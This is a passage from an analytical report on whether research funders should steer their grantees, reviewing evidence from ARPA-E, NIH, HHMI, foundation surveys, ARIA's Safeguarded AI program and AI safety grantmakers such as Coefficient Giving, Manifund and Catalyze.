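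The intermediaries in the nonprofit trial were closer to a funder's position, because they gave both advice and grants. When an intermediary and a nonprofit disagreed about what to work on, most intermediaries relied on persuasion, although one was fairly rigid about its own priorities. The trial wasn't designed to show whether the advice or the money produced the improvements, or whether persuasion worked better than insistence. The grants were also small, and Minzner and colleagues suggest that some nonprofits dropped out because the money wasn't worth the effort of going through the program. An organization with one main funder doesn't really have that choice.

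The participants in all four studies had applied for the programs. Chatterji and colleagues think this helps explain the large effect they found, since people who travel to a retreat for advice are more likely to act on it. Grantees who applied only for money may be less receptive. In the nonprofit trial, where many applicants were mainly hoping for a grant, almost a third of those assigned to receive help reported getting no individual advice.

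None of the studies tested advice about which research question to pursue. Camuffo's study came closest, but its instructors taught founders how to judge their own ideas and let them choose which to pursue.

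## Research agencies that steer their grantees

Government research agencies are a closer match for alignment funders than venture capitalists or business trainers are, because they pay for knowledge and own no share of what comes of it. This means they can't judge their advice by whether a company makes money, as investors can. Some agencies also decide what problems researchers should work on, which none of the advisers in the trials did.

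The best-known of these agencies is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958. Several other agencies copy its methods, including ARPA-E, which funds energy research, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a large program on AI safety.

### How a program director works

ARPA-E gives each program's director, a role DARPA calls program manager, most of the control over the program. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes the job. Directors serve renewable three-year terms. They start by looking for "white space", meaning ideas that hardly anyone has explored or gaps that other funders have left. They then turn one of these into a program and pitch it to colleagues, who try to find its flaws. Several former directors said the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

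Outside experts score the teams' proposals, but the director doesn't have to follow their ranking. Once a project is under way, the agency reviews the team's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. The director can change the milestones, budget or timeline, and the law that set up the agency requires directors to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations. Other staff help each team plan how to bring its technology to market. The director's job therefore includes mentoring teams and making connections, but consists mainly of steering projects.

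ARPA-E also holds an open call every three years for proposals on anything within its mission. An official told ExecutiveGov that the call helps the agency discover areas "that we had no idea existed."

At most public science funders, by contrast, scientists think up the projects, panels of other scientists score them, and the funder's staff rarely intervene after the award. Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, in her 2019 slides *ARPA*, distinguishes between who has the ideas and who controls the project once it has begun. At the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, scientists do both. DARPA sets the mission, and its staff have a lot of power over how projects run. A funder could also set the problem and then leave researchers alone, or let them choose the problem but manage them closely.

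### Changing projects midway

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) draws on ARPA-E's internal data to study how directors use their power over ongoing projects. Directors changed projects often, most commonly their timelines. They responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, so they used this power more to limit losses than to expand projects that were going well.

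Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that ended up about the same size, such as one planned for two years and another cut from three years to two. Projects whose budget or timeline the agency had cut were less likely to produce short-term results such as papers or patents. The most likely explanation is that directors could tell which projects were doing badly. But losing a third of its time can also disrupt a team, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from that disruption.

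Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also takes plenty of risk at the start. That's plausible, but they observed only what happened to the projects that directors cut, not what those projects would have produced with their full budgets. This matters because stopping projects halfway can easily lose more than it saves.

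Suppose a funder starts 20 projects that each cost $1 million a year for two years, and five of them would succeed if they ran to the end. Without a review, the funder spends $40 million on five successes, or $8 million each. Now suppose it reviews every project after a year and stops the ones that look poor.

| How well the review works | Good projects stopped | Bad projects stopped | Total spending | Cost per success |
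|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $40m | $8.0m |
| 10% of good projects and 60% of bad ones look poor | 0.5 | 9 | $30.5m | $6.8m |
| 40% of good projects and 50% of bad ones look poor | 2 | 7.5 | $30.5m | $10.2m |

Both reviews stop 9.5 projects on average and save the same amount of money, but the good review lowers the cost per success while the poor one raises it. Stopping projects at random would raise it further, because half the money has already been spent by the time of the review. A funder that reviews projects midway therefore needs to be clearly better than chance at spotting the bad ones. Outsiders would see an agency with a poor review as just as decisive as one with a good review.

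Directors also have discretion over which projects to start. Goldstein and Kearney found in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that ARPA-E's directors tended to pick proposals that the outside experts disagreed about, and that this caused no significant loss in short-term performance. A panel that averages its scores would turn down many of these proposals. This suggests that a well-informed individual can take unusual risks without wasting money, although ARPA-E's purpose isn't to improve short-term performance.

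Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports on a Nature Energy study in which start-ups funded by ARPA-E patented at twice the rate of comparison groups but were no more likely to succeed as businesses. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. Anna Goldstein argued that it is still useful to know that such risky projects did no worse than safer ones. But the agency chose these companies, so neither the patenting result nor the business result isolates the effect of its involvement.

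The National Academies committee thought active management was important to ARPA-E. It drew on interviews with current and former staff, who may well believe in their own methods, and on data from the agency's first six years, which it considered too short a period for firm conclusions. It also said an agency could fail with features like this or succeed without them. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes its writer's surprise at how little anyone knew about what makes agencies of this kind work. The writer had spent 11 years at such agencies before helping to set up one for health. There are only a handful of these agencies, and they differ in too many ways for a simple comparison.

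### Where the model fits

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the DARPA model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system."

Research is mission-oriented when the funder wants a specific result, such as cheaper batteries, rather than just more knowledge of chemistry. That goal gives a director a reason to choose one good project over another.

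Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Private investors tend to avoid a technology in the early, slow stage because the payoff is too far away, but a funder that brings in a few capable teams might speed it up. A director has less to do once performance levels off.

An innovation system is inefficient when good ideas don't get the money or the people they need. For example, two groups might each have half of a solution and not know about each other. A director who visits both can connect them. If researchers, funders and companies already find one another easily, the director adds paperwork but little value.

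This argument rests on how the agencies work and where they seem to have done well, so it is more an informed judgment than a test. It also assumes a capable director. A poor one has the same authority and can lead a young field in the wrong direction before anybody has enough evidence to object.

### Asking for products or asking for ideas

The strongest evidence on funders specifying research topics comes from the US Air Force. Like other large federal agencies, it has to spend part of its research budget on small companies, through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. In the usual "conventional" competitions, the military specifies what it wants. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force added "open" competitions,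 in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might use, and ran them alongside the conventional ones.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that scored just high enough to win an award with companies that just missed one in the same competition. The comparison around Start-Up Chile's admission cutoff used the same method.

Howell and colleagues measured three kinds of later success: venture capital investment, patents, and military contracts from outside the small-business program. These contracts are a sign that some part of the military wanted the technology enough to buy it from another budget. Winning an open award increased all three, while winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of them. Howell and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that a conventional award did increase a company's chance of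 winning more defense awards from the same small-business program. Some companies seem to have become good at winning these awards without producing much that anyone else wanted.

The open and conventional competitions attracted different companies, so comparing them doesn't show that a conventional winner would have done better with an open award. Suppose that 12% of companies just above the line in open competitions went on to raise venture capital, against 8% just below it, while the figure in conventional competitions was 5% on both sides. The award would then raise the chance of getting venture capital by four percentage points in open competitions and have no effect in conventional ones. But if open competitions mostly drew young companies, which can gain a lot from a first customer, the four-point increase might be due to the companies' youth rather than the freedom to choose a topic.

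Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness matters separately from the kind of company it attracts. Some of that evidence comes from conventional topics, which varied in how specific they were. In the 2021 draft, winning did increase innovation when the topic was less specific. But the Air Force didn't assign specificity at random, and vague topics may be more common in areas like software, where companies can easily find other customers.

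SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology companies, objected that neither the study nor the Air Force's own report compared the open awards with the traditional program. The study does cover both kinds of competition, but the objection has some force because the method compares winners with near-winners within each competition and doesn't directly compare open winners with conventional ones. The outcomes the study measures may also favor the open awards. If a company works out how to test the Air Force's resistive materials, that may be all the Air Force needed, but the company will have nothing to show a venture capitalist. One would still expect some useful conventional projects to lead to larger military contracts, and the study found no such effect.

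The evidence against narrow topics is therefore quite strong for this program. But it concerns companies that sell products, and compares asking for a specific product with asking for almost anything. Most research funders do something in between, such as specifying a problem but not a method.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that names a topic also has to persuade researchers to work on it. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how much money this takes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose most of their own projects, but also sets aside money for particular topics and publishes requests for applications on them. Myers measured how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

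Scientists were much more responsive to requests that closely matched their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the results. According to the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes one standard deviation as a small difference in practice.

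These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. With $20 million a year, a funder could support 60 scientists at that price to continue in their own direction, or 15 at the higher price to change direction slightly. For the change to be worth the money, each scientist who changed direction would have to do four times as much good as one who didn't.

In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal at the NIH's current levels of spending. The 2020 published version is slightly more favorable to directed research, and suggests that the extra cost may be more than offset because directed grants attract more productive scientists.

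Established NIH scientists have laboratories, students and reputations tied to their subject, and they have other ways to get funding. A recent graduate or a small nonprofit with one possible funder has much less to give up and would probably change subjects for less money.

Myers's results also suggest that a call for proposals mainly attracts researchers who are already close to the topic and wanted to do similar work anyway, and does much less to persuade others to switch. For a funder that wants more work on a neglected problem, supporting people before they have settled on a subject may be cheaper than trying to redirect them afterwards.

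### Freedom with demanding reviews

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is the usual counterexample to DARPA. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them work on what they liked. Its first review was fairly forgiving, and scientists who failed a review got about two more years of funding to wind down. A standard NIH grant paid for a particular project over three to five years, and the money stopped if the scientist couldn't renew the grant.

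Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), partly to test Manso's theory that exploration requires tolerance for early failure. They studied 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, as Slate describes. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants.

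The institute picks outstanding people, so the two groups differed from the start. The researchers used publications and other characteristics to estimate how likely each scientist was to be appointed. They then gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

| Outcome | Effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
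| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +96% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | +35% |

The researchers see the rise in poorly cited papers as a sign that these scientists took more risks. If the institute had just picked people on the verge of great success, those people should have failed less often. The scientists' papers also covered more new subjects after their appointment.

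The figures support this only in part. The total number of papers rose by 39% and the number of failures by 35%, so the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). This result is even better for the institute than the theory predicts, but it would also appear if the institute's judges had noticed promise that doesn't show in publication records. The weighting can't remove differences that nobody recorded, so this evidence is weaker than the Air Force study.

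The study also doesn't show what happens when a funder provides money and has no further involvement. The institute reviews its scientists seriously and gives them detailed comments from eminent researchers, along with prestige and often more money than an NIH grant would provide. Because the study compares one package with another, it can't show how much of the gain came from freedom, the longer timescale or the feedback. Mentoring may well have helped, but the institute didn't combine it with instructions about what to study.

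### When steering is likely to pay

DARPA and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute both allow research to change course when the results are surprising, although DARPA lets the manager change the plan and the institute leaves that to the scientist. The least flexible approach, specifying the product or the steps in advance and holding recipients to them, has the worst results in these studies. This is true of the Air Force's conventional awards and, less certainly, of standard project grants.

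Whether the funder or the researcher should choose the direction depends partly on who knows more. The Air Force knows its own aircraft, but it can't know everything that small companies might invent. A program director who comes from a field and spends months talking to people across it may see gaps that no single laboratory can. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, directing researchers makes most sense for a funder with that kind of knowledge, and much less for a grantmaker who has read a few papers.

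Whether steering helps also depends on how soon anyone can tell if the work is going well. At its quarterly reviews, ARPA-E can check whether a battery still holds its charge after a thousand cycles. With a new theory in biology, a year of confusing results may mean that the idea is wrong or that it's about to work. A review at that point would be closer to the bad one in the example above, so a funder would do better to wait.

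Funders can also reduce the cost of moving researchers to new topics by naming a problem and leaving the method open, because more researchers will find that the problem is close to their existing work. This approach relies less on the funder's own knowledge, too. Good DARPA programs work roughly this way, and the Air Force's better results with broader topics are consistent with it, but no study has tested the approach directly.

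### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA has applied this model to AI safety. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The first program director, a software engineer named David Dalrymple and known as davidad, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in areas like energy grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would check an AI system's proposed actions against a formal model of the world. Dalrymple hoped that showing this could work would help build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind such a gatekeeper.

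The program had three parts. One would build mathematical tools for describing systems and checking proofs about them, another would develop AI that used those tools well, and the last would test both on real problems. ARIA set aside £18 million for the AI part and planned to give it all to one nonprofit. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency would first fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

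The day-to-day steering was meant to be fairly gentle. In its call for the £18 million grant, ARIA asked applicants to propose technical milestones, which they would settle with the program team. The winner would send short quarterly reports and meet the program's other researchers at quarterly events.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the money was supposed to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the program would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the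 mathematical tools.

ARIA then dropped its plan for a second round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Teams from the first round could finish their projects. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new program plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. A call for proposals that month invited some teams to build secure software and others to attack it. The program now accepts proposals for secure software on a rolling basis. Selected teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner tries to break what they build.

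Cancelling the £18 million grant looks sensible. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt 16,000 lines of bioinformatics software, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Specialized models from a two-year project might well have been out of date before they were finished. Under an ordinary grant, the nonprofit would have kept the money and its list of promised results until the end of 2027.

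ARIA could see this from public evidence of how fast AI models were improving, which was also available to the applicants. But the applicants had spent months on their proposals and had little reason to announce that the project was no longer worth doing. ARIA was willing to act on the evidence, which is easier for a funder with nothing to lose by stopping. ARIA also doesn't try to spend its whole budget. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), it spent £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed to spend that year, and it regards the freedom to stop or expand programs as a way of getting value for money.

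The change also had drawbacks. If all five places were filled, the teams spent a total of 17.5 months on proposals for a grant that didn't exist in the end. ARIA paid for that time, but good researchers may hesitate to enter its next competition. Cancelling a project that was already running would have been worse, and ARIA left the contracts of the teams working on mathematical tools unchanged. Cybersecurity is also some way from the original aim of making powerful AI safe to use. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once led a DARPA program that used mathematical proofs to protect military software from hackers. Her experience may make ARIA better at judging this kind of work, or just more attracted to it.

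All of this comes from the people who made the decisions, and ARIA doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the program. It lists several of the theory projects as closed, without explaining whether they finished on schedule or ended early. During 2025–26 it introduced a yearly evaluation of each program to guide its own spending. It also issued a 2025 tender for an outside contractor to interview the teams it funds and look for early signs of results. These interviews might show whether researchers found the steering useful, though those who hope for more funding may not be frank.

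An evaluation of Safeguarded AI would have to choose between the program's original goals, much of which it has given up on, and its current ones, which include applications it has barely started on. Judging it against either set would not show what the same researchers would have done with £59 million and no program director. The government has left ARIA to measure its own impact, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, and will formally review the agency only after ten years of operation. Since ARIA was set up in 2023, that review will come about five years after Safeguarded AI ends.

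## What foundations, grantees and AI safety funders report

ARIA plans to learn about its programs partly by asking the teams it funds. Foundations have surveyed their grantees for many years, and these surveys cover more organizations than any of the trials did. But they measure what grantees think of a funder's help, which can differ from what the help achieved.

### A little help or a lot

The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *More Than Money* (2008) examined what foundations give besides grants. The research group used earlier surveys of charities funded by 148 foundations and of staff at foundations with at least $100 million in assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Still Lag In Providing Essential Support, New Reports Find* (2008). It also interviewed staff and grantees of three foundations.

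The study covered 14 kinds of help. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Assistance beyond the grant* sorts them into three groups. Management help includes advice on strategy or accounting. Field-related help includes research on what works and introductions to leading figures. The third group includes staff training and the use of the funder's offices. Most of this help is mentoring or connecting, and very little is steering.

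At a typical large foundation, 44% of grantees got help beyond the grant, usually only two or three kinds, the Center for Effective Philanthropy later recalled. Getting a little help made no visible difference to how grantees rated their experience with the funder. Their ratings were substantially better only when the help was comprehensive or focused on the grantee's own field. About 10% of grantees got help that made a meaningful difference to their ratings. Bridgespan's *More than Money*, a summary for donors, advises concentrating help where it can do the most good, or else "just write the check."

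However, the most helpful funders also managed fewer, larger grants. Funders that gave comprehensive or field-focused help managed fewer than 30 active grants, with a median of more than $100,000, while those that gave little or no help often managed close to 80, with a median of less than $25,000. Grantees with very helpful funders therefore tended to get at least four times as much money from them, which could explain the better ratings. Some foundations also gave the most help to their best grantees. The Wallace Foundation, one of the three that the Center profiled as examples, chose to give more intensive support to the sites that had made the most progress.

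The finding about small amounts of help is more convincing because grantees had good reason to be polite about that help. But funders may have given occasional help mainly to grantees in trouble, which would hide any benefit.

Few foundations would have noticed if their help to grantees had failed. In Buteau's *Data Point Finding Out Whether Your Assistance to Grantees Makes a Difference*, about a third of foundation leaders and staff said they always followed up on the help they gave. Of that third, 10% looked for evidence that anything had changed, or about 3% of everyone who answered.

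### Large gifts without advice

The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has taken a hands-off approach. Since 2020 she has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations. They can spend the money on anything, at any time, and have to write few if any reports. Many of the gifts came as a surprise, because Scott's team researched the recipients without telling them.

The Center studied these gifts for three years. For the final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), it surveyed the leaders of recipient organizations one to four years after the gift and received 813 replies, a response rate of 43%. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the organization's budget for the previous year.

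| What leaders said | Share |
|---|---|
| The gift moderately or significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission | 93% |
| They had no challenges in receiving or using it | 81% |
| They had a major challenge | 2% |
| It made fundraising easier | 50% |
| It made fundraising harder | 13% |
| They expected some or a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs | 28% |

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits with similar budgets, fields and revenue sources. In the two years after the gift, recipients' spending grew by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% for the other nonprofits. Recipients also had about twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

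An organization that receives most of a year's budget in one payment will have more to spend and save, so these figures mainly show that recipients didn't quickly waste the money. Scott's team had also looked for stable finances, a record of results and experienced leaders. The comparison group didn't have to meet those standards, so it probably included weaker organizations.

There is less evidence on what the money achieved. Nearly 70% of leaders collected information on the effects of the gift, most commonly by counting the people they served. Between 56% and 61% of leaders said their new or expanded programs had been very successful, and fewer than 1% said they had been unsuccessful. Most of the others reported some success or said it was too early to tell. So few reported failures suggest that the programs were safe choices or that leaders judged them generously. If a research funder's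 grantees reported so few failures, they might not be taking enough risks.

The study is good evidence that established organizations can handle a large gift without a funder's guidance. It doesn't show that guidance would have been useless, because no group received the same money along with advice. Even without introductions from Scott, 61% of leaders used the gift to show other funders that their organization was credible, and about half believed it had brought them new funders.

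Only 8% of the organizations described themselves as research organizations, and the median recipient had 50 staff. A three-person lab with a first-time director may need more help than these organizations did.

### Why grantees' answers lean favorable

Bridgespan (2024) warns donors that nonprofits find it hard to object when a donor oversteps, because they need the money. AI safety grantmakers have the same problem. One told 80,000 Hours that they found praise hard to believe because they couldn't tell how much of it was due to their position of power.

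Anonymous surveys reduce grantees' fear of criticizing a funder but not their gratitude, and leaders who report on a gift are also judging their own use of it. The organizations that reply may also differ from those that don't. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues checked whether size and location affected who replied, but they couldn't check whether organizations with problems were less likely to answer. If 10% of the majority that didn't reply had a major challenge, the share among all the organizations would be between 6% and 7%, instead of the 2% found among those that replied. The Center has also received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for this study.

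Neither study assigned help at random. Foundation staff chose which grantees to advise, and Scott's team chose which organizations to fund, so selection effects could explain part of both results.

### Advice to existing AI safety organizations

AI safety funders mostly report individual cases, and one of the best known is the training program MATS. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, as saying that in 2019 the funder made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, which later became MATS. MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort, and it now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 participants each.

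Berger's 2019 date for the grant is puzzling. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced in December 2021 that a trial of MATS had been running for six weeks. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, said its three grants to MATS totaling $195,000 followed support it gave in May 2021. The 2019 grant may have gone to an earlier project by the same group, or Berger may have given the wrong year.

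Either way, the funder mainly contributed money. It kept funding the program as it grew, including a grant of about $2 million from Open Philanthropy for the third cohort, but Berger does not credit its advice, nor is that advice credited in the grant records. The students already wanted to run a program, and another donor could have provided the $250,000. A small early grant can have a very large effect, as it did here, which is a reason to choose grantees well and early.

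Advice played a clearer part at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety, and suggested that IAPS expand beyond research and start one for practical policy skills. IAPS had considered this before, but according to 80,000 Hours, Hazell's advice and a grant from Coefficient were the deciding factors.

Coefficient gave the advice and the money together, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more. If IAPS lacked only the money, Coefficient could have achieved the same result by announcing that it would pay for fellowships. IAPS might also have started a fellowship later anyway. The benefit also depends on what research IAPS staff could have done in the time they spent running the fellowship.

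80,000 Hours gives other examples of grantmakers connecting people. One grantmaker traveled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job to help run an AI safety organization. Another found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive, and a third arranged media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists. The trip probably had the largest effect, since the researcher might not have changed jobs without it, but 80,000 Hours doesn't report how the organization did afterwards.

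More recently, Coefficient Giving has been urging its grantees to grow. It says it encouraged Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist, to propose a bigger plan. Its grantmakers then recommended more than $70 million over two years. They also encouraged Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, to grow, and recommended $68 million over three years. That is more than double Epoch's total from Coefficient over the previous four years, and at least 2.7 times as much per year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

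When a funder encourages grantees in this way, it is partly telling them how much it will pay. A director who asks for $10 million because that seems to be the limit will ask for more on hearing that $30 million is possible. This information is useful, but a funder can convey it in one email. Redwood and Epoch might also have asked for more unprompted once they saw Coefficient's budget growing. Both were already well regarded, and the new grants are too recent to have produced much research.

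### Starting new organizations

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small research group. It launched in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in July, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

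About a third of Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is conditional. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. These conditions affect how large Resolution becomes, not what it finds. Its founders also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a worthwhile result. Manso's theory supports this kind of arrangement, because a bonus for early breakthroughs would push researchers toward questions they are more sure of answering.

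The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, which left little time for mentoring. The founders were experienced researchers who already knew what they wanted to do. Without the grant, they would probably have continued similar work in their old jobs or started on a smaller scale. The grant's benefit is what one large organization can achieve beyond that, minus what the AI Security Institute lost when its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several colleagues left.

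In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for more people to start ambitious AI safety organizations. It is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching candidates directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with partners.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch it. Larger grants, for expansion or for exceptionally strong founding teams, can exceed $200 million. Coefficient lists organizations it would like to see but invites other ideas, so it steers founders fairly lightly. It also advises them to talk to people already working on the problem and consider joining them instead. With a founder's consent, it can pass promising for-profit ideas to investors.

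Tailwind is too new to have results. The number of organizations it launches will be a poor measure of its success, because some founders would have started something anyway and others will have left useful jobs.

An earlier program shows what the first results might look like. Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety organizations, ran a pilot that began online and continued in person in London in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze then introduced eleven organizations, most of which were looking for money. In its report on the pilot, Catalyze highlighted three:

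| Organization | Work | Amount sought | Raised through Catalyze's donor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Turning research on AI control into usable products | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Wiser Human | Modeling threats from AI agents and testing safeguards | $400,000 | $15,000 |
| Coordinal Research | Automating safety research | $500,000, across two earlier plans | $110,000 |

The three raised a total of $315,000 from the network, about 23% of what they wanted, although they may have raised more elsewhere. Since Catalyze chose them as promising examples, the others may well have raised less.

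Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who was working on an unnamed project, created Coordinal together, so two of the original eleven became one. Coordinal, Luthien and Wiser Human were all active when Catalyze reported on the pilot. The program has no public survival rate because Catalyze doesn't appear to have published a later account of the other seven: TamperSec, Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research, Aintelope and AI Leadership Collective.

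Participants estimated that the program had sped up their progress by about 11 months on average. Mehta couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without it, and credited the mentoring, networking and help in finding a co-founder. Mehta knows the history better than any outsider, but founders can't observe what they would have done with those months without the program. The partnership and the donations, which both came from connecting people, are firmer evidence than the estimate.

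### Help before the grant

Funders can also advise applicants before choosing among them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this in its Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing access worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025). Its advisers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The UK government also invited investors to offer alignment start-ups venture funding.

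The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. Institute staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their budgets, their plans and their explanations of how the work would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The project had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

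Applicants find advice at this stage hard to ignore because they know the adviser's institution is about to decide on their proposals. The advice may improve the proposals or just bring them closer to what reviewers like. The institute hasn't reported which happened, but it could find out more than most funders can. Its weakest shortlisted applicants got advice but probably had little chance of a grant, while the strongest applicants it rejected before the shortlist got no advice and no grant. Comparing what these two groups did next would give a rough estimate of the advice's effect.

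### A seat on OpenAI's board

The AI safety grant that gave a funder the most formal influence went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's links with groups studying AI risks. The plan included a formal vote as well as mentoring and connecting.

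The funder said in advance that it would judge its partnership with OpenAI by whether it had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in the funder's own thinking. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, but it doesn't appear to have published the findings. Board members usually have to keep what they learn confidential, so even a very successful board seat can leave little public evidence.

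Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that the board seat had allowed Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has harmed the world by speeding up AI, and agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. In these remarks he defends OpenAI's record but doesn't identify a decision that the board seat changed.

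In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) thought Open Philanthropy gave too much for its seat on OpenAI's board. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, the lab must have been getting Open Philanthropy's public support instead. If Hoffman was right, OpenAI gained influence too, because a leading safety funder had vouched for it.

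Other critics worry that the grant accelerated AI development. OpenAI had other wealthy backers, so without the grant it would most likely have raised more from them or looked for outside investment sooner. That makes it less likely that the grant sped up development much, but it also means the grant gave Open Philanthropy limited bargaining power.

The relationship was also unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such connections can give a funder good information, but they make it harder to judge a grantee impartially. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic, a rival. When a funder's influence depends on one person, the funder can lose that influence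 for reasons unrelated to the grantee.

### Funders that choose and step back

Some AI safety funders put most of their effort into choosing what to fund. Manifund's regrantors, many of them researchers, mostly make small grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant, and often includes the regrantor's reasons. Regrantors can also invite applications. For example, the researcher Neel Nanda asked Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, to apply, and then gave it $200,000.

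Manifund's favorite success is Timaeus. In 2023, four regrantors gave its founders about $143,000 to find out whether a new approach to understanding neural networks was worth pursuing. One regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored a founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS and so knew more about him than most funders could. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, admits the team would probably have found money elsewhere, but thinks Manifund's grant helped it start several months sooner. Hoogland agrees about the timing and adds that the public grant gave the team credibility with other funders.

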